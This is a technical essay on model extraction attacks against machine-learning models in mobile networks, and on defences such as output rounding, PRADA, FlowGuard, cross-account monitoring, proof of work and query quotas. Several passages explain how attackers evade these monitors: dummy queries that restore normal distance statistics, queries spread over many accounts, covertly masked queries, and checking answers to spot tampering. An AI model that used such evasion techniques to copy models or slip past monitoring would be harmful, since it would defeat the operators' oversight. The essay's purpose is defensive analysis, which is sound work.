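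The jammer in this experiment learned the timing pattern of the traffic rather than copying a model. But a partner who wanted to train a surrogate on analytics would benefit from the same gap in the Y1 specification, which requires mutual TLS but does not define detailed auditing of consumers, or any analysis of their behaviour, once they have authenticated. A quota would not have helped, since collecting 227 reports at one per second takes less than four minutes.

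The operator could instead give partners less precise or less recent data. Averages over a minute would hide most short bursts from a jammer and give a surrogate fewer and less precise examples. Honest partners that need fresh figures, such as services that coordinate vehicles, would be worse off.

Staff and contractors can have more access than any partner. In *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks*, a master's thesis written in collaboration with Nokia, Kumar (2024) considers attackers among the manufacturer's developers, its maintenance team and the operator's contractors. Anyone inside the radio network who can see a model's inputs and outputs has what Kumar calls passive query access. A maintenance engineer may need this access to find a fault. The operator could grant it for the length of the repair and log what the engineer exports.

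3GPP's study recognised that a core network function that has authenticated correctly may later misbehave, and that other functions should then stop trusting it. The study considered having the NWDAF monitor for such behaviour, but 3GPP decided not to pursue standards for this in that work.

### Why the edge is harder to protect

An operator can put its core network in a few guarded data centres, but edge equipment has to be near the users. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that security measures are difficult to keep consistent across many locations. If an operator runs the same model at 500 edge sites and 99% of them have the right settings, five do not, and an attacker needs only one of those.

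Quotas are also weaker when each site keeps its own count. If each of the 500 sites allows a customer 100 queries a day, a customer who can use them all gets 50,000 a day, enough to collect the 108,200 labels for the small neural network in just over two days. The operator can prevent this by counting each customer's queries centrally. Checking the central count before each answer adds a delay, so the operator might let sites answer at once and report their counts every few minutes.

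Computing power is limited at the edge, and security competes for it with the services that customers pay for. Zhao and colleagues therefore judge the conflict between security and usefulness to be sharper at the edge than in the cloud. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* reports that IPsec, a standard way to encrypt network traffic, adds 57 bytes to every packet on the E2 interface between base stations and a RIC, plus encryption time.

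An edge server may also have several tenants, such as an operator's admission model, a factory's video analysis and a game company's software. Each tenant legitimately runs code on the machine, so a mistake in separating them could expose the model's inputs and outputs without an API call. Separate accounts and encryption keys, along with strict limits on communication between tenants, reduce the risk. For the most valuable models, an operator could reserve a whole machine.

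Many security analyses, including Kumar's thesis, assume that unauthorised people cannot reach the base station or its data links. This is reasonable for a locked and monitored site, but less so for a unit on the ceiling of a shopping centre. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) shows that O-RAN's design allows trained models to run on the distributed and centralised units as well as on the RICs. Someone who opened such a unit might be able to take the model itself. Zhao and colleagues list secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden from the rest of the machine, among the defences. These protect the stored model and its calculations, but not the answers, which have to leave the enclave.

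### Telecom breaches and the lack of a documented case

Access controls at telecom companies do fail. Gajjar and colleagues cite a fault in Virgin Media O2's 4G settings that exposed the locations and types of customers' devices, an intrusion at NTT Com that affected nearly 18,000 organisations, and a malware attack on SK Telecom that leaked 26.96 million user records. They also report that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed basic flaws such as default passwords for a large proportion of telecom breaches.

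None of these three incidents was a model extraction. The evidence that someone could copy a network's models comes from testbeds, simulations and threat analyses, and none of it documents anyone copying a live operator's management model. That is only mildly reassuring, because when an application copies a model by reading data it has permission to read, there is no break-in to discover, and an operator with incomplete logs might never find out.

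The breaches are also better evidence for other dangers than for model extraction. An intruder with enough access to an operator's systems to collect a model's answers may be able to take the model file itself. Habler and colleagues describe a catalogue in the O-RAN design that stores finished models and the features they use. Extraction makes most sense for an attacker who can see a model's answers but can't reach that catalogue, which fits a supplier or partner better than an outside hacker.

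Whether access controls are weak enough to allow the attack therefore depends on who is attacking. An outsider needs the operator to make a mistake, such as leaving a default password in place or an interface without authentication. The audits make such mistakes plausible, but they did not examine any operator's network. A partner with permission to read a model's inputs and outputs can copy it even when every control works as intended. To mislead the original model, the partner also needs either some influence over what the network measures or write access, which some rApps have as part of their normal function.

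## Defences against callers who are allowed to query

An operator has to give a paying partner the model's answers. Once a caller has permission to query, the operator can only make copying slower, less accurate or easier to notice. Most available defences act on queries, so the operator still depends on permissions against an application that only reads stored records.

### Less informative answers

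The simplest defence is to round the scores or return only labels, but neither reliably prevents extraction. Rounding barely moved the decision boundary in the two-feature example, and Tramèr and colleagues copied models without scores by sending 20 to 100 times as many queries. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, found that surrogates trained on labels alone agreed with their targets almost as often as surrogates trained on probabilities. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, cite a label-only attack whose copies reached about 93% of the target's performance on two standard sets of photographs.

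Hiding scores is more effective against an attacker who wants to mislead the model. In every set-up that Juuti and colleagues tried, perturbations transferred better from surrogates trained on probabilities than from surrogates trained on labels alone. A probability shows how quickly the answer changes around an input, and the attacker needs that information to get the surrogate's gradients right.

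*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) points out that restricting a model's outputs also makes it less useful to honest users. Without full scores, for example, a program that switches off cells can no longer keep more spare capacity when a forecast is uncertain. An operator could limit this loss by giving full scores to its own programs and only labels to partners.

Keeping the model's design secret can make attacks less effective without affecting honest users. Juuti and colleagues tried 20 combinations in which the surrogate had more or fewer layers than the target. Attacks transferred less well than with matching designs in 19 of them, and transfer fell by more than half in 11. But many network applications come from open-source projects, so their designs are public. In Gajjar and colleagues' jamming experiment, the success of universal perturbations also depended little on whether the attacker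 knew the design.

### Altered answers

An operator can also return answers that are slightly wrong. The mildest version changes the scores but keeps the same top class, for example by reporting "botnet, 0.7" instead of "botnet, 0.93". This does not affect honest users who need only the label, but as Mei and colleagues point out, an attacker can discard the scores and train on the labels.

*QUEEN* (2024) presents a stronger method for queries that would reveal a lot about the model. A surrogate learns by moving its own prediction p towards the answer y that it receives. If the operator returns

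2p − y

the surrogate moves just as far in the wrong direction. Suppose the true score is 0.9 and the surrogate currently predicts 0.7. The operator returns 0.5, and the surrogate's prediction falls when it should rise. The operator cannot see the surrogate, so it has to estimate p with a copy of its own. An honest caller who happens to send the same query also receives 0.5, and the method cannot work on an interface that returns only labels.

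If the API returns only labels, the operator can flip some of them at random. An attacker can undo this by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. If the operator flips 20% of labels independently, 11 repeats reduce the attacker's error to about 1.2%. The 2018 paper *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* proves that random changes of this kind raise the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor. Returning the same wrong label every time would defeat simple repetition, but honest callers would also get that wrong label every time.

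Altering everyone's answers greatly harms legitimate callers, so many defences alter answers only for callers who look suspicious. These defences can work only as well as the detector that picks out those callers.

### PRADA and its successors

PRADA is a detector that looks at how one client's queries relate to each other. Honest queries tend to lie at irregular distances from one another, and a histogram of those distances is close to a bell curve. An attacker who creates queries by altering earlier ones in fixed steps produces spikes in the histogram. For each client, PRADA works as follows:

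1. Take a new query and find the class that the target model assigns to it.
2. Measure the distance from this query to the nearest stored query in the same class, and add that distance to a list.
3. Store the query too, unless it is unusually close to one already stored.
4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, remove any that lie over three standard deviations from the average.
5. Compute the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the distances fit a bell curve.
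6. Raise an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, with δ set to 0.96, Juuti and colleagues detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries and their own stronger attack after 130. Both attacks began with 100 real images, so they were detected within 30 queries of switching to synthetic ones. An attack in the style of Tramèr and colleagues went undetected for 5,560 queries because it started with 5,000 random inputs. There were no false alarms.

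An early alarm limits the transfer of adversarial examples to the target more than it limits the surrogate's fidelity. After querying with its 100 real images, the stronger attack had a surrogate that agreed with the target on 83% of test digits, but perturbations built on that surrogate made the target give the attacker's chosen wrong answer only 6.5% of the time. With 102,400 queries, those figures would have risen to 98% and 39%.

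The false alarms were worse on a traffic-sign classifier. When a client sent successive photographs of the same sign from an approaching car, many of the distances were very small, and PRADA raised many false alarms at the threshold needed to catch the strongest attack. Successive readings in network telemetry are also similar, since a cell's load at 10:15 is usually close to its load at 10:00. An operator would have to set δ using each honest consumer's normal queries.

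PRADA also starts too late to protect the simplest models, because it needs over 100 distances and copying a two-class logistic model took Tramèr and colleagues only 41 queries on average. To escape detection on larger models, an attacker could add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten extra queries for every useful one. They based the estimate on distances alone, and their own attempts to construct such queries failed, so the real number may be higher.

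Mei and colleagues found a larger gap in PRADA's defence against attackers who query with real images from another dataset. The distances between those images look as natural as the distances between an honest user's queries. When its thresholds were set to catch 95% of these attack queries, PRADA also flagged between 18% and 96% of honest ones, depending on the dataset.

Their own detector compares each account's recent queries with the model's training data. It keeps a window of the last 16 or 32 queries, uses the target's internal layers to turn them into features, and checks whether the average and spread of those features match the training data for each class. With a single feature, the distance is

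(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation in the training data, and μ₂ and σ₂ those in the window. If the total over all classes is too large, the account gets random labels. Catching 95% of malicious queries meant flagging at most 5% of honest ones, or 6% when honest users' images came from a somewhat different source. The check added less than 5 milliseconds per query.

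These results assume that attackers have little data resembling the target's training data. Mei and colleagues argue that someone with plenty of such data could train a comparable model without stealing one, but that model would not reproduce the target's own mistakes. On a RIC, a supplier whose application reads live telemetry has plenty of realistic data, and its queries would closely match the training data.

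### Detection that does not depend on identity

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* that detectors that examine each client alone fail when an attacker spreads queries over many identities. An operator can avoid this weakness by examining either the content of each query or all callers together.

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. The defender trains a second model on legitimate inputs to estimate how probable an input is, and a filter in front of the target blocks any query whose estimated probability is too low. The researchers tested two attacks that generate queries from noise, without any real data. The filter caught 96.5% of one attack's queries and all of the other's, and it did equally well when the queries came from 100 clients. It also blocked 17% of legitimate queries.

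That false-alarm rate is too high for most network uses. A consumer that sends one query a minute would lose about 245 answers a day. If one query in 1,000 came from an attacker, only about one blocked query in 177 would be malicious. The test was also small, with 200 attack queries and 200 legitimate ones in each condition. The researchers tested the filter on photographs, although they designed it for intrusion detection in energy systems.

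Blocking improbable inputs creates a further problem for an intrusion detector, because a new kind of attack on the network is also improbable traffic. The filter might keep the detector from examining the flows it is meant to catch. An operator could avoid this by having the detector classify every flow for internal use and withholding only the reply to the outside caller when a flow is improbable.

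The second approach is to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested it on real chatbot conversations. The monitor summarised the topics of each account's queries over a week, then looked for accounts whose topics differed from the usual mix in the same way. It compared the week's most distinctive group with those of earlier weeks. Khilar fixed the design before testing it on 17 new weeks of conversations.

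In those weeks, three versions of the monitor caught 86% to 100% of campaigns built from a set of mathematics questions, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that examined accounts one by one had caught almost none in earlier tests. When half of each account's queries were ordinary ones, only one version still worked, and it caught 50% to 96% of campaigns, depending on the test. A small student model learned at most 42% as much from campaigns that escaped every version as from an undisguised campaign.

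Honest users also coordinate, which limits how well this method works. Ten accounts running a standard mathematics test, as a customer comparing models might, triggered a false alarm from the best version every time. Hundreds of network functions may ask about the same few cells during an outage, and a monitor could mistake that for a coordinated attack. The method also needs a large share of the accounts to be hostile. Khilar's 50 attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored in the main tests, and at 2.5% or less no version was both sensitive and reliable. If three of an operator's 20 partners colluded, the hostile share would be 15%, but 20 accounts may be too few for the statistics to work.

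A monitor that learns from recent history can learn to treat an attack already under way as normal. When a campaign grew gradually during the weeks used to set the alarm threshold, the best version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older history for comparison, which an operator could do with few resources.

### Karchmer's limit on watching queries

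No amount of engineering may fix monitoring completely. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studied defences that try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers from copying the model. Karchmer proved that a defence cannot be sound under four assumptions:

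1. It runs efficiently (in polynomial time).
2. It meets a basic standard of completeness.
3. The target's behaviour could come from a decision tree of moderate (polynomial) size.
4. A problem called learning parity with noise is hard to solve.

The fourth assumption concerns the problem of finding a secret set of positions in a string of bits. A solver sees many random strings, each labelled with whether the bits in those positions add up to an odd or an even number, but some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers believe that no efficient program can find the secret positions. Karchmer's proof needs the stronger assumption that even considerably slower programs fail.

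The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which showed how to make useful queries that look random. The attacker uses a secret to generate a mask and adds it to each query. The masked query looks like a random string to anyone without the secret, but the attacker can use the secret to combine the answers to many such queries and learn the model. A monitor that could tell these queries from random ones could also solve the parity problem.

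The result rules out a general guarantee for operators, but some monitors may still help. Canetti and Karchmer's masked queries look like strings of independent random bits. Real traffic features depend on each other, since a flow with more packets usually has more bytes, so masked queries would stand out on an interface whose honest callers send realistic flows. Karchmer extended the method to some other distributions, but it still requires independent features and a target that depends on only a few of them. The theorem also describes only how the attacker's effort grows with the size of the problem, so an attack on a particular detector might not fit within a particular quota.

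Canetti and Karchmer also considered altered answers. An attacker who already has some genuine answers from the target can mix disguised test questions among the real ones and stop when the replies don't match the answers they have. A partner that can see some of the network's actual decisions would have such answers.

### Proof of work and changes of model

Operators can also deter copying by making callers do extra computation for each query. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes that callers solve a puzzle before they receive an answer, with harder puzzles for callers whose queries reveal more about the model. In a typical puzzle, the caller looks for a number whose hash begins with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero bit doubles the work, but the operator can check the solution with a single hash.

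Suppose a caller's computer makes 10 million attempts a second. With k = 20, a puzzle takes about 0.1 seconds, and collecting the 108,200 labels for Tramèr and colleagues' small neural network adds three hours of computing. With k = 27, a puzzle takes 13 seconds and the same attack takes 17 days, though an attacker with 17 such computers could finish in one day. The 41 queries for a logistic model, also with k = 27, would take one computer nine minutes.

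An honest caller wrongly given the harder puzzle would wait 13 seconds for each answer. A partner planning next week's capacity could tolerate that delay, but an xApp, which has to act within a second, could not. Proof of work therefore suits slow interfaces to outside companies better than those inside a control loop.

The operator can also change the model often, by retraining it or switching among several. Mamede and colleagues found that perturbations transfer better between similar models, so an old surrogate may remain useful after the same network is retrained on slightly newer data. Switching to a model with a different design and features would disrupt the attack more. However, the operator would have to test every model in the rotation, and consumers with thresholds tuned to one model's scores might behave differently with the next.

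### Watermarks

Some defences protect the owner's claim to the model but do not protect the network. *Proof-of-Learning* distinguishes methods that restrict what each answer reveals from methods that check whether a suspected model is a stolen copy. Watermarking is a method of the second kind, in which the owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. If somebody else's model gives the same unusual answers, the owner has evidence of copying.

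This could help in a dispute with a supplier that sells a suspiciously similar product. It does not stop an attacker from using a surrogate to plan evasive traffic, and the owner may never be able to test a surrogate that the attacker keeps private. In Benzaïd and Taleb's scenario, the surrogate is inside the botnet's malware, so investigators might recover it, but only after the attack. If the operator had given each partner differently marked answers, investigators might be able to tell from the recovered copy whose access the attacker had used.

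A watermark can also weaken a security model. The detector is designed to return unusual outputs for the secret inputs, and if one of those outputs is "benign", an attacker who finds the input can use it to evade the detector. The owner should therefore choose inputs that no harmful traffic could produce.

### The 2026 advisory and network operators

In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies adopt three countermeasures. A network operator could use two of them with little change.

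One defence is to monitor prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. The agencies mention accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. An operator can apply stricter versions of these checks because its callers are few, known and predictable. A traffic-steering application, for example, should ask only about the cells it steers, at regular intervals, with values close to what those cells report. The operator can record this expected behaviour in a profile for each caller and investigate departures from it. It would immediately notice a flow with an impossible combination of features, or a long series of inputs that differ in one value.

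The profile has to allow for faults and large public events, when honest callers also behave unusually. It can't detect a caller that copies the model using only its normal queries, although copying this way is slower.

Model developers, cloud companies and resellers can also share information to help them recognise parts of the same campaign. This matters to operators that buy the same model from one supplier, because an attacker could collect some of the model's answers from each operator without exceeding any quota. Only a comparison of the operators' records would reveal the total. The operators would have to agree on how to share those records without exposing customers' data or business secrets.

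The agencies' remaining recommendation, to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, is much riskier in a network. A chatbot user can ignore a worse answer, but a network function may act on it within a second. Suppose a function requests ten classifications a second and the operator's detector wrongly flags 1% of them. If the operator answers each flagged request with a random choice between "benign" and "malicious", the function receives about 4,300 wrong labels a day, and the defence causes the same kind of harm as the attack.

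An operator could give altered answers only to outside partners whose systems do not feed decisions back into the network. For internal callers, it would be safer to refuse the request openly, so that the function can switch to a fallback rule, or to keep answering while staff investigate. The agencies also report that the distillers check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures, so subtle changes may not deceive a capable attacker for long.

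### A query budget

A quota does not require the operator to recognise an attack. If the attacker needs N queries, each caller may send q a day, and m callers cooperate, the attack takes

N / (q · m) days

The table shows the time for a single caller, using the averages that Tramèr and colleagues reported and assuming that the operator spreads each day's quota evenly over the day.

| Target and output | Queries | 100 a day | 1,000 a day | 10,000 a day |
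|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes, scores | 41 | 10 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Logistic regression, two classes, labels | 827 | 8 days | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Small neural network, scores | 5,410 | 54 days | 5.4 days | 13 hours |
| Small neural network, labels | 108,200 | 3 years | 108 days | 11 days |

If the operator retrains the model every R days and the attacker starts again each time, the attacker has an up-to-date copy for this share of the time:

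1 − N / (q · m · R)

If the API returns scores and the neural network is retrained weekly, a single caller making 1,000 queries a day finishes copying the network after 5.4 days and has a current copy 23% of the time. At 500 queries a day, the caller can't finish the copy before the next update. But two callers who make 500 queries a day each and pool their results also have a current copy 23% of the time.

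An attacker does not have to start again each time the model is retrained. Suppose each weekly update changes the model's label on 2% of inputs and none of them change back. The model is updated 15 times while an attacker collects 108,200 labels at 1,000 a day, and by the end about 14% of those labels are out of date. A surrogate trained on them would be far from exact, but rough surrogates were enough for Papernot and colleagues' attacks. Retraining therefore protects better against equation solving than against an attacker who needs only a rough copy.

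A theorem in *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control of them, shows how a safe quota depends on the model. For answers to randomly drawn inputs, the total N must stay below

c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error that a copy should not get below, δ is the accepted chance of failure and c is a constant. Simple models can therefore safely give fewer answers. Preventing even a rough copy, with 10% error, requires a quarter of the quota that would prevent one with 5% error when d dominates. The constant is unspecified, so the formula cannot produce an actual quota, and an attacker who chooses the inputs may need fewer answers than it suggests.

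Legitimate use may also require a quota that is too high to be safe. A consumer that needs a forecast for each of 200 cells every 15 minutes sends 19,200 queries a day. A general quota that large would let an attacker collect all 108,200 labels in under six days, before the next weekly update. The operator could instead allow one forecast per cell every 15 minutes and take the inputs from its own telemetry. The consumer would still get every forecast it needs, but an attacker using its account could no longer submit inputs chosen to reveal the model.
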